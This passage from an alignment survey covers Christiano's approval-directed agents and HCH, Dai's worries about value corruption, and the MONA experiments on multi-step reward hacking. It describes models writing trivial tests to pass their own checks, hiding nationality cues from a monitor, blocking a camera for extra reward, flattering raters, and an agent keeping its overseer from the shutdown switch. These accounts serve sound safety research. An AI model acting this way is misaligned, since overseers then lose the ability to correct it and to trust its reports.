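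For this reason Dai wanted a way to recover from corruption. In his hybrid design, the AI's ultimate goal refers to idealized people, such as emulations living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. At first the AI learns from real people, because it cannot yet work out what the idealized ones would conclude. If real people later become corrupted, a more capable AI can work out its aims again from the original definition. This adds a backup to the kind of goal Christiano defined with his simulated human in 2012. The backup still depends on how the idealized people reflect. One reader doubted that they could judge a situation from afar better than the people living in it. Christiano answered that they could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgment.

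Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether AI would be good at philosophy. Dai argued that if people had made little progress on metaphilosophy by the time they built human-level AI, the AI would probably not help much either. Shah saw no reason why human neglect of a subject should make an AI bad at it, and Shah seems right about this. Dai also argued that companies earn more from technical ability than from philosophical ability, so they may build AIs that speed up technology much more than the wisdom needed to handle it. Shah answered that the internet is full of philosophical writing that an AI can learn from.

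Shah also pointed out that philosophical progress over recent centuries seems to have improved the world faster than new technology has damaged people's values. He admitted that this is weak evidence. If our ancestors' values had become corrupted, we would have inherited the corrupted values and called the change progress.

### A pause for thought

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted a long reflection, a period in which humanity, having made itself reasonably safe, works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Dai cites an interview with MacAskill for the suggestion that this might take thousands or millions of years. Dai himself thought it fairly likely that it would take at least a hundred.

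Unlike Christiano's simulated person, participants in a long reflection would live in the real world, in large numbers, with institutions that outlast any one of them. They could publish their reasons, maintain rival schools of thought and reopen old decisions, which would make errors easier to correct. But they could also pass on a shared error for centuries. The communities with the most children or the most persuasive preachers might come to dominate the discussion, so the plan would have to deal with selection as well as drift. Throughout the period, people would also need to stop anyone from settling space or developing dangerous technology, which requires something close to Bostrom's singleton.

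A shorter pause might bring much of the benefit. In a recent exchange about Dai's concerns, one participant argued that extending a pause from six months to a year would help more than extending it from one decade to two. If there is a limit to how much people can gain by solving a problem, each extra year should eventually add less. Dai is less optimistic, writing in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, and that slow progress in comparable fields suggests this may take at least several decades. If a partial theory cannot stop a determined manipulator, the returns may stay small until someone completes the theory, and only then jump.

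In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued against choosing a particular utopia to aim for, because people do not know enough about the best possible future and could make today's errors permanent. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation, published summaries of two related papers. *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers whether morally motivated people would steer the world towards a near-best future. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers whether the future's course could soon become fixed. If it does, people may lose the chance to reflect.

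It is hard to test whether reflective people will converge. Their agreement is good evidence if they began with different assumptions and met the arguments in different orders, but much weaker evidence if they share the same blind spots. A 2026 Forethought interview discussed a version of this problem for AI advisers. If people reject any moral conclusion that seems weird to them, they may lock in something mediocre, since a real discovery could also seem weird at first. But people who accept weird conclusions too readily are easy to manipulate. Another interview that year, between Forethought and Dai, discussed whether a good future needs philosophers to converge or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Institutions could let people who disagree live by different values, though those people would still need common rules on matters such as who may create new minds.

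### Philosophy that people would endorse

Carlsmith's 2026 essay takes a position between Dai's and Christiano's. He agrees that AIs will constantly have to apply human concepts to cases no human has faced, and that doing so well takes "human-like philosophy", the kind that people would endorse on reflection. But he denies that anyone has to solve the great philosophical questions, or even know how to solve them, before building advanced AI. He argues that people have always taken the next few steps without knowing the whole path. They get philosophical questions wrong all the time, but most of these mistakes are survivable because people can correct them later.

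This lowers the standard an AI has to meet. Carlsmith argued in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the previous essay in the series, that an AI with somewhat alien motives could still follow instructions safely. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill people or escape from its operators. So he would first build AIs that reliably avoid such things, then use their help with more delicate questions, such as how to govern space. They might also help people develop whole brain emulation.

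He expects advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy eventually, but worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. An AI might understand how people would extend the idea of honesty to a new case and still extend it differently. Its values might also drift as it reflects. It might begin with a commitment to honesty, decide that other values outweigh it, and start deceiving people.

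Training an AI to do philosophy well is difficult because nobody can check the answers against the world. Forecasters can practise on questions that resolve within a month, but no later event shows that an ethical theory was correct. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, regards this as the biggest part of the challenge, though he is fairly optimistic that AIs can overcome it. MacAskill describes ChatGPT as remarkably useful for analytic philosophy. This is encouraging evidence of ability, but philosophers who use it can still reject its bad arguments, and they may not be able to once it argues better than they do.

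Carlsmith admits that the question of what counts as manipulation cannot wait for better AIs. Any AI advanced enough to help with the other questions will probably be able to manipulate the people it works with, so it must already know what manipulation is and care about avoiding it. Often it could not just ask them, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. It might also foresee that people would give opposite answers depending on how it described the case. Any guidance it received about manipulation would then partly reflect its own choice of description.

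## Agents that act on predicted human approval

Designers who don't trust a thousand years of reflection can rely on much less. In 2014 Christiano proposed an AI that would only have to predict what a person would think of its next action after considering it for a few hours. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he called the AI Arthur and named its overseer, the person whose judgment directs it, Hugh.

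For each possible action *a*, Arthur estimates the rating R(*a*), between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give it if he thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(*a*)]. Christiano called such an agent approval-directed. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action whose consequences it expects to best serve its goal.

The two rules can lead to opposite actions. Suppose Hugh tells Arthur to shut down in the middle of a job, and Arthur predicts that finishing the job would do more good. If Arthur pursues a goal under which finishing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2, it keeps running and has a reason to keep Hugh away from the switch. If Arthur follows predicted approval, it might predict that Hugh would rate stopping at 0.9 and ignoring him at 0.1, so it stops. Christiano discusses this case, without the numbers, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*.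 If stopping would cause a disaster, Hugh might want Arthur to ignore the order.

The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it could have found better ones.

Hugh also has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if it drives across, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests penalising unnecessary caution only slightly. If Hugh gave a needless detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating would be just over 0.995 and Arthur would take it.

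### Why mistakes should be milder

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and someone will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people might change the goal if they found out. Arthur has a reason to hide an error only if Hugh would approve of hiding it. Arthur can also replace its own methods of reasoning, or even its overseer, if Hugh would approve, so an early design mistake need not be permanent.

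Judging an action also takes less wisdom than judging the whole future. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond and Arthur must pick a box. Hugh only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond given what Arthur knows, not find out where it is. A few hours at a desk might be enough, and Hugh is less likely to lose touch with reality in that time than the simulated person in Christiano's 2012 definition.

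Christiano later used the name act-based agents for approval-directed agents and two similar designs: imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. All three rely on people's short-term preferences. Someone playing chess may want, from narrowest to broadest, to castle, to keep a bishop, to win, to earn respect for a research team, and to live a fulfilling life. Act-based agents rely on the narrower preferences. Christiano admitted in his essay on Arbital that he didn't know exactly what changes between narrow and broad preferences, or at what point errors become dangerous.

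He pictured the right interpretation of human preferences as the centre of a huge crater of good-enough interpretations. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and won't manipulate her, and her answers will lead it towards the centre. Even a very crude model of people includes that they don't want their AI to kill them.

### Whether Arthur would predict Hugh correctly

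Yudkowsky thought this too optimistic. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that an AI trained to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but with a notion of utility slightly different from theirs. Its predictions could be right in ordinary cases, but it might then find an unusual action that scores very highly by its own notion and kills the user, and predict that she would approve.

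Christiano replied that any human would find this prediction comically bad, so the question is whether a machine would also notice that it was bad, or at least doubtful. He allowed that the flaw might seem obvious to people only because they are predicting other people. Language models have learned about people's objections, which makes his view more plausible. But they learned this from what people have written, and Yudkowsky was worried about actions nobody has thought of.

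In a comment on the same essay, Ryan Carey pointed out that the danger depends on how the agent uses its predictions. Suppose Arthur's model of Hugh wrongly gives a top rating to one action in 10,000. An agent that picks an action at random will almost certainly avoid these misrated actions. An agent that compares 100,000 randomly drawn actions has a 99.995% chance of including at least one, and it may well choose one because of its rating. A stronger Arthur may therefore need a more accurate model of Hugh.

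### Making Hugh a better judge

Act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, so Hugh has to become a better judge as Arthur becomes more capable. This is easier because Arthur mostly predicts Hugh's ratings instead of asking for them. Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate a decision if he had assistants, powerful computers and far more time than the decision would be worth in practice. Arthur can also predict Hugh's ratings of very small decisions, such as which position a chess program should examine next. A program that makes billions of small decisions, each of which Hugh would approve, could play much better than he does.

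An early version of Arthur might help Hugh rate plans by gathering evidence and pointing out flaws. With that help, Hugh could oversee a somewhat more capable successor, which would then help him oversee the next one. Arthur might eventually rate plans itself. Christiano thought Hugh needed only to stay fairly close to the AI in ability, perhaps taking days to evaluate a decision that it made in seconds. He meant the arrangement to last only until society had become ten or a hundred times as capable. He later extended the idea by letting the overseer consult copies of himself, who can consult copies in turn.

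Each round depends on the one before, because Hugh has to recognise which changes would make him a better judge and relies on Arthur's advice to do so. Christiano expected the overseer's values to stay the same as the overseer changed, but nothing in the design ensures this. If Hugh's values drift a little in each round, Arthur will follow them.

### Arthur's inner decisions

To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur must decide which facts to look up and which calculations to run. If it makes these decisions to get high ratings, it contains a goal-directed agent after all. That agent would have a reason to search for plans that Hugh overrates because he misunderstands them.

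Christiano therefore wanted the inner decisions to be approval-directed as well. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for plans that fool him. Not every inner decision can be made this way. Arthur must move data around in its memory before it can consult its model of Hugh, so at the lowest level it just follows its program.

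*Abstract approval-direction* compares two standards for the levels in between. Designers could give each inner decision its own rating or judge it by whether it improves the rating of the final action. Christiano preferred separate ratings where practical, though he didn't think the second, looser standard was obviously dangerous. But Hugh can misjudge an inner step as easily as an outer one, perhaps more easily, since inner steps may be unlike anything he has seen before.

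Current training methods make either standard hard to enforce. Developers adjust a neural network until its outputs score well, but they don't choose how it produces them. As Christiano noted, an agent that earns high approval in tests may not seek approval afterwards. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet many people use contraception.

### Whose decision theory

Christiano hoped approval-direction would spare designers from choosing a decision theory. Philosophers disagree about cases such as Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the open one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because the choice cannot change what is already inside, while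 evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box because people who do so nearly always get the million dollars.

In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld found that two decision theories can be involved when an approval-directed agent faces a Newcomb-like problem. The agent, Arthur, uses one to choose the action with the highest rating, and the human overseer, Hugh, uses one to work out how much an action is worth. The situation determines which theory describes Arthur's behaviour.

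If Hugh rates Arthur's choice without looking in the closed box, his ratings depend on his own decision theory, and Arthur takes the option Hugh rates higher. But if Hugh counts the money and then rates the result, Arthur faces Newcomb's problem again, with ratings in place of dollars, and its choice depends on its own decision theory. Hugh's judgment fully determines Arthur's choice only if he rates the action and ignores the outcome. This distinction also became important when researchers trained real models on approval.

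### Training on one step at a time

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Agents sometimes earn reward without doing what their designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a form of approval-direction against hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved reward later.

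Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent at step *i* to maximise

rᵢ + the expected sum of all later rewards

A harmless-looking action can therefore get credit for the payoff it sets up. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it trains the agent to maximise only

rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval)

The approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps don't count towards the current step. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent no incentive to control future states or rewards. They don't claim that the agent will never hack, since it could find a hack by accident or have a tendency to hack from earlier training.

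They compared the two methods in three settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested its program only on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on tests it had not written.

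In another setting, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. In the invented data, nationality matched the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded this limit by writing gloomier summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and a monitor checking for references to nationality detected almost none. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

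The last setting was a small grid where an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. The second box was worth 100 steps and a game lasted at most 50, so blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes always earned more. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera. Under MONA it did not, and even an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training learned to stop.

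In an interview, Filan (2025) questioned David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, about the programming result, since trivial tests can be correct and a rater that judged only correctness would give the agent no reason to write thorough ones. Lindner replied that the rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although nobody had told it to, and that a human would also find ten identical tests odd. His team had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone. MONA removes a reason to write bad tests, but it still depends on an overseer that prefers good ones.

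### What the agent gives up

An agent trained this way can't learn an excellent strategy if it makes no sense to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be very good. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought this was a weaker objection than it seems, because the experts took the move seriously once they saw it. A panel of strong players with time to debate might have approved it.

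People can often recognise a good idea they would not have had themselves, so MONA can do better than imitation. If the overseer accurately rates each action by how well he would do if he took over afterwards, the agent does at least as well as a perfect copy of him, because it can always choose the action he would have chosen. Lindner thought his own feedback could produce an agent much better at research than he is, and that feedback from stronger researchers could produce an even better one, though nobody has shown how much better.

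Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can still find and fix most reward hacks. They propose it for future systems whose hacks people can't detect. By then, companies that train on results may have more capable products, so competition would favour that method even though it gives less protection against reward hacking.

### When approval depends on results

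The protection can disappear if the overseer looks at the actual outcomes. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The hidden signals returned because the copy also responded to the tone of the summaries. A prediction market could have the same effect, since traders who noticed the trick would forecast a high reward without telling the overseer why.

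An overseer who merely imagines the future can make this mistake too. Filan raised an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, foresees that the book will sell well, and approves, without realising that it will do so as propaganda for AI. On Filan's analysis, MONA fails if the overseer foresees the payoff but not how it will come about. It is safe if he doesn't foresee the payoff, or if he sees exactly how it will come about.

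Lindner agreed, but he thought people would rarely be in this position. The situation could become more common as overseers get more help. If Hugh relies on AI forecasters that predict results accurately but explain them badly, he will often know that a plan will succeed without knowing how.

Overseers of large systems would probably use a model trained on examples of human approval, because no person can rate every step. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried a simple version of this in the grid game. In data released with MONA, an ordinarily trained network hacked 91.5% of the time, while one trained with perfect approval never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety here, because an agent that usually fails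 at the task may not be able to hack. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once.

### Flattering the overseer

MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. Suppose Hugh asks Arthur what it thinks of his business plan. If Hugh would rate honest criticism 0.6 and praise 0.9, Arthur praises the plan. This is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, and it takes no long-term planning. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot solve it, and their proof shows that the agent still has an incentive to influence its current rating, for instance by making a human rater expect good results. More generally, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says that each component developers add to a reward gives the model something new to exploit.

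Models trained on human ratings have shown this problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model flattered them. The company thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), models can learn to please human evaluators, or to get high scores from the reward models that stand in for them, instead of doing the task.

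More training against a flawed measure may make this worse. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests two closely related models on the same tasks and finds substantially more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3, which had less reinforcement learning. The tasks involve software tools, so the result is only indirect evidence about flattery. Developers can suppress the hacks they recognise. When training its MiMo-V2.6 models, Xiaomi cancelled the reward whenever a grader confirmed a hack, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training. But that figure excludes any hacks the grader missed, and flattery is most effective when people don't recognise it.

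One remedy, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025, is to train agents on ratings that people give after seeing the consequences. Hugh might think less of Arthur's praise after watching a simulation in which his own business fails. Farquhar and colleagues worry that this would bring back multi-step hacks, because approval would again depend on results. Overseers who rely on consequences are harder to win over with flattery, but an agent can arrange consequences that mislead them. Farquhar and colleagues would keep approval based on foresight and give overseers better tools for judging single actions.

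With those tools, a person still looks at something an AI has chosen. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano warned that an agent could optimise an action so heavily that merely viewing it would distort the overseer's judgment, and some researchers think this rules out the approach. He noted that the agent has an incentive to do this only when it shows its actions to a human, which it need not do every time it acts. But Arthur has to learn its model of Hugh from the times when it does show him its actions. If Arthur misleads Hugh during training, it may later predict his ratings perfectly and still serve him badly.

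Approval-direction therefore limits part of the corruption problem and leaves the rest dependent on the overseer's judgment. An agent that gains nothing from future ratings has less reason to seize power or tamper with sensors, and small-scale experiments with MONA support this. The overseer must still judge each action correctly while the agent gets better at pleasing him. One mistake could also do lasting damage, because Arthur can change its own overseer if Hugh approves. If Arthur persuades Hugh to hand over to someone worse, its design will lead it to serve the new overseer.

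## Humans consulting copies of themselves

An approval-directed agent needs an overseer who can judge its actions even when the agent is more capable than the overseer. Giving the overseer, Hugh, centuries to think might make him a better judge, but his values could change in that time. Christiano's alternative leaves Hugh as he is and lets him ask copies of himself for help, and those copies can ask further copies.

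### A machine that answers as Hugh would

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), an essay he first posted in 2016, Christiano imagined that Hugh has a question-answering machine. It answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Write H(q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to a question q when he can consult a machine M. Christiano's machine satisfies

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q

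Paul Christiano called this scheme HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested a name that contains itself. When Hugh, the human in the scheme, consults the machine, he gets the answer of a copy of himself who could also consult it. Each answer can therefore draw on a tree of copies, with Hugh at the root. In the ideal version, every answer comes back instantly.

Christiano thought this was his best precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh, so he also defined versions that developers could try to build. HCHᴾ is algorithm P's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Max-HCHᴬ is the output of a learning algorithm A optimizing for the highest rating from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ. A prediction market could also supply the answers. None of these can be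 more capable than the algorithm or the traders behind it.

Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* contrasts max-HCHᴬ with an agent that seeks the highest rating from the ideal HCH. Christiano expected the second to choose better actions, but ordinary training could not produce it because nobody can find out what ratings HCH would give.

### How the questions come to an end

If Hugh always passed his question on unchanged, his copies would do the same and nobody would ever work on it. Hugh therefore has to answer the questions he can handle and break the others into easier ones.

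A budget makes sure this process stops. Ought, a nonprofit that studied how groups can think through problems in small pieces, describes one in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each person has 15 minutes, and the whole tree of questions is limited to a fixed number of calls to such people. Anyone who asks a subquestion decides how much of the remaining budget to give it, and gets back whatever is left over. A copy with no budget left must answer alone or admit that he can't.

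Without a limit, the definition may fit more than one machine, or none. Suppose Hugh's own estimate of some number is 10, and he averages it with the machine's answer to the same question. The machine's answer x must satisfy x = (10 + x)/2, so it can only be 10. But if Hugh repeats the machine's answer, every number satisfies the definition, and if he gives the opposite of its answer to a yes-or-no question, no answer does.

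One of Christiano's readers worried about a stranger solution, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A machine that always returned this answer would satisfy the definition as well as a wise machine. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't unique unless every chain of questions ends. He wouldn't count on a method to find the good solution by itself, so designers would have to rule out the bad ones.

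Limiting the depth solves the uniqueness problem. Let M₀(q) be Hugh's answer to q without a machine, and let Mₖ(q) = H(q, Mₖ₋₁). Each machine then depends only on the one before it, so there is exactly one for each depth. A brainwashing message can still appear in such a tree, but some copy of Hugh has to come up with it or find it in what he reads.

### One question and 121 people

Suppose a town asks Hugh whether to build a flood wall. He asks his copies what floods would cost without a wall, what the wall would cost, and whether the money could protect people better another way. The copy working on the cost of floods asks how often the river floods, how high the water rises and what stands in its path. The copy estimating how often it floods asks what the town's records show, how reliable they are and whether rainfall is changing. The copy with the records splits them into three periods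 of thirty years, and three copies at the bottom each count the floods in one period.

They report two, three and six floods. The copy above them reports eleven floods in ninety years, most of them recent. The next copy up combines this with the answers about reliability and rainfall, and estimates the present risk at about one flood every six years. If a flood does £3 million of damage, the average cost is about £500,000 a year, which Hugh can compare with the price of the wall. The copies who counted floods didn't need to know about the proposed wall.

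The records might be too long for anyone to read in 15 minutes. Ought therefore lets a copy pass on a pointer, a label that stands for a document, without opening the document. Another copy can open it or split it into parts, each with its own label. A group could then sort a list of a million items that no member has seen in full.

In the basic version, a copy is gone once he has answered. In strong HCH, another copy can send him follow-up questions, and he remembers the earlier exchange. Each reply comes with a pointer to his new state, but the old state remains available, so the person asking can go back to it and try a different question. Copies can also refer one another to a copy who has already studied a topic. Ought can't save real people's states, so it proposes giving a new person the written record and accepting the loss of anything the last person thought but didn't write down.

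### How errors build up

If every copy asks three subquestions and there are four levels below the root, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 people. Suppose each is right 99% of the time and one mistake anywhere spoils the final answer. The chance that Hugh gets the right answer is then

0.99¹²¹ ≈ 0.30

This count is pessimistic, since a miscounted flood might not change the decision about the wall. But it shows why Ought says a larger tree needs more reliable members. For the tree to be right 90% of the time under the same rule, each person could make a mistake only about once in 1,150 questions.

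Checking answers helps a good deal. If whoever asked a question notices a wrong answer nine times out of ten and has the work redone, the final answer is right about 87% of the time, provided the checks never reject good answers. But a copy who sees only a short reply may catch fewer mistakes.

Hugh could also ask three copies each question and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 questions, and the final answer is right 96% of the time. But exact copies who read the same words may well make the same mistake. The table gives the result when the three copies share some of their errors.

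| Share of errors that all three copies make together | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| One in ten | 86% |
| Half | 54% |
| All | 30% |

If one error in ten is shared, even a thousand copies per question can't raise the chance above 89%. Rewording the question or giving the copies different background reading might make their errors more independent, if those errors come from the wording or the reading. Neither helps with a mistaken belief that Hugh already held when the designers copied him.

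### Whether hard thinking divides into short pieces

HCH limits drift in much the same way that resets limit it in emulations. Each copy starts as the Hugh the designers chose, works for perhaps 15 minutes or a day, and stops before he has had time to change much. A very large tree could do millions of years of thinking in total without any single person living through them.

This works only if short pieces of thinking can add up to the solution of a hard problem. Ought calls the study of this question factored cognition. A reader asked Christiano what a tree could achieve with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person. Such a tree would contain 1.1 billion people, who together would do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that the tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, though he said most people weren't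 so optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

Yudkowsky (2018) made a similar objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagined copies who know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He could think of no everyday analogy that would explain the method well enough for an engineer to use it. The copies might arrive at it by blindly following the steps of a larger program, but then their good intentions would not influence what the program did.

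He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. The room as a whole may produce excellent Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the food he likes. Similarly, a copy who doesn't understand a design can't tell whether it will help or harm people.

Christiano agreed that a system made of good parts can still turn out bad. He argued that a system goes wrong because of specific pressures inside it, such as a search for whatever scores highest, so designers could try to combine copies without creating those pressures. He conceded that a tree can't do better than a person who thinks for as long as they like, but he expected even people with short lives to reach good enough answers eventually. He wanted to settle the disagreement by experiment, on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected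 different results.

Yudkowsky was much less worried about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he thought could do nice things. But over long lives, the copies' values would again drift. Keeping each copy's life short protects his values, but may also keep him from understanding what he is working on.

### Tests with people

The main experiment, by Ought (2020), tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, using short quotations from the review and sometimes intermediate claims. Another expert picked quotations that counted against each step. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the other steps, and the claim passed only if all its steps passed.

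Ought analysed 2,722 judgments on arguments about 49 reviews, about half of them for false claims.

| What the judges saw | True claims that passed | Passed claims that were true | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Intermediate claims as well | 42% | 91% | 69% |

Judging an argument in pieces was better than guessing, but these figures overstate how well the method works. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought had to choose how to combine their ratings and how high the result had to be for a step to pass. It made these choices separately for each row after seeing the data. Under a simpler rule, which passed a step if about three-quarters of its judges rated it above 50%, only 59% of the fullest arguments were judged correctly. Ought also says that the results don't show whether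 the intermediate claims made a real difference.

One false claim that judges accepted was that a film was about activists in high school. The expert defending it quoted the review calling the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Several remarks in the review made this clear, but no short quotation did, so the opposing expert had nothing good to quote. Judges also had trouble noticing missing evidence, which happened with eight of the nine false claims that passed under the plainer rule.

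True claims often failed because a reviewer showed his opinion over several paragraphs without stating it in any one sentence. Requiring every step to pass made this worse. If judges passed each sound step 80% of the time, an argument with four sound steps would pass only 41% of the time.

Ought hoped that larger arguments would leave room for this kind of evidence, and that experts could do better if allowed to explain their objections as well as quote, but it had not tried either change. The experiment also tested only part of what HCH requires, because the experts had read the whole review and had already divided the problem for the judges.

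In a relay experiment, participants had to divide more of the problem themselves. They took turns working on a programming puzzle for a few minutes each and left notes in a shared document. One participant told John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that people spent most of their time catching up and repeating one another's work, and that eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone. Shah had predicted that ten minutes would be too short for the harder puzzles and was more hopeful about half an hour. A relay also requires each person to catch up on everything that came before, whereas a person in a tree can work on a small question without reading the rest.

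### Whether HCH is just a bureaucracy

In 2022 Wentworth cited the relay in what he described as a deliberately one-sided rant against HCH. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and argued that people already know how badly bureaucracies work. Most officials are decent and want to help, so replacing them with well-meaning copies would not solve the main problem. In his view, organisations fail because it's hard to divide a task before anyone understands it, and hard for the people doing the parts to tell one another what they need.

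Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who doesn't know the law writing a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. He expected an owner who had also studied law to write a much better contract than the pair. Businesses have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but they still have no general solution. An engineer said that, in his experience, ten people can design a better product than one, but only because they keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

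Dai replied that economists usually attribute waste in organisations to their members' differing interests. Copies of one person have the same values, and in the ideal tree their labour is free. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter added that even colleagues who share goals often can't tell how much work a request will create for the person they ask.

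Shah pointed out that because every member is the same, designers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating and teach it once, whereas a company has to train each employee separately. Wentworth accepted this and thought people should make testing it a priority. He found Shah's argument that a tree could be vastly larger than any human organisation less convincing, since organisations seem to get worse as they grow.

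Other critics thought Wentworth had overstated his case, because companies do things that no individual could. He agreed that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But a tree that has to solve AI alignment must divide nearly every problem that arises, and one that can't be divided may block the rest. Dai and Shah make the stronger case about motives and training costs, but neither reply helps much with a problem that someone has to understand as a whole. The film reviews suggest that such problems occur even in a single page of text.

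### Drift, persuasion and selection inside the tree

The tree as a whole can drift even if every copy keeps Hugh's values. Suppose Hugh asks how the town can protect its residents from floods. One copy asks how to reduce the number of people who report flood damage, which seems a reasonable measure of progress. A copy below him, who sees only this question, finds that a longer claim form would reduce the number of reports. Each copy has responded sensibly to the question he was given, but a longer form does nothing to keep people safe. Ought recognises that a tree can fail in this way even when no step looks like a mistake to the copy taking it. It suggests letting a copy call up a record of the whole tree and ask other copies to examine it. But they would also have to examine the record in small pieces, so this helps only if they can already divide large problems well.

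Strong HCH can also reintroduce drift within a single copy, because someone who answers follow-up questions for the equivalent of years has time to change. Hugh can return to an earlier state, but he has to realise that something has gone wrong and know how far back to go.

Corruption can spread faster than drift. A copy might come across what looks like a proof that he will be tortured forever unless he gives a certain answer. If the argument works on him, it will probably work on every copy who reads it, so a majority vote offers no protection. Dai noted that a hostile AI outside the tree could also cause this by writing a message that looks harmless but leads the copies who study it to produce the dangerous argument themselves.

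Wentworth described how selection could make this worse. A copy near the bottom might ignore his question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The more compelling his reply is to each reader, the further up it is likely to get. In the tree with ten levels, nine readers in turn must pass on a message from the bottom for it to change the final answer. This happens in about 0.2% of cases if each reader passes it on half the time, and in 39% if each does so nine times out of ten. A true and important warning can reach the top this way, but so can a false one that suits Hugh's prejudices. If one copy in a million wrote such a message, this tree would contain more than a thousand of them, and the most compelling would have the best chance of reaching the top.

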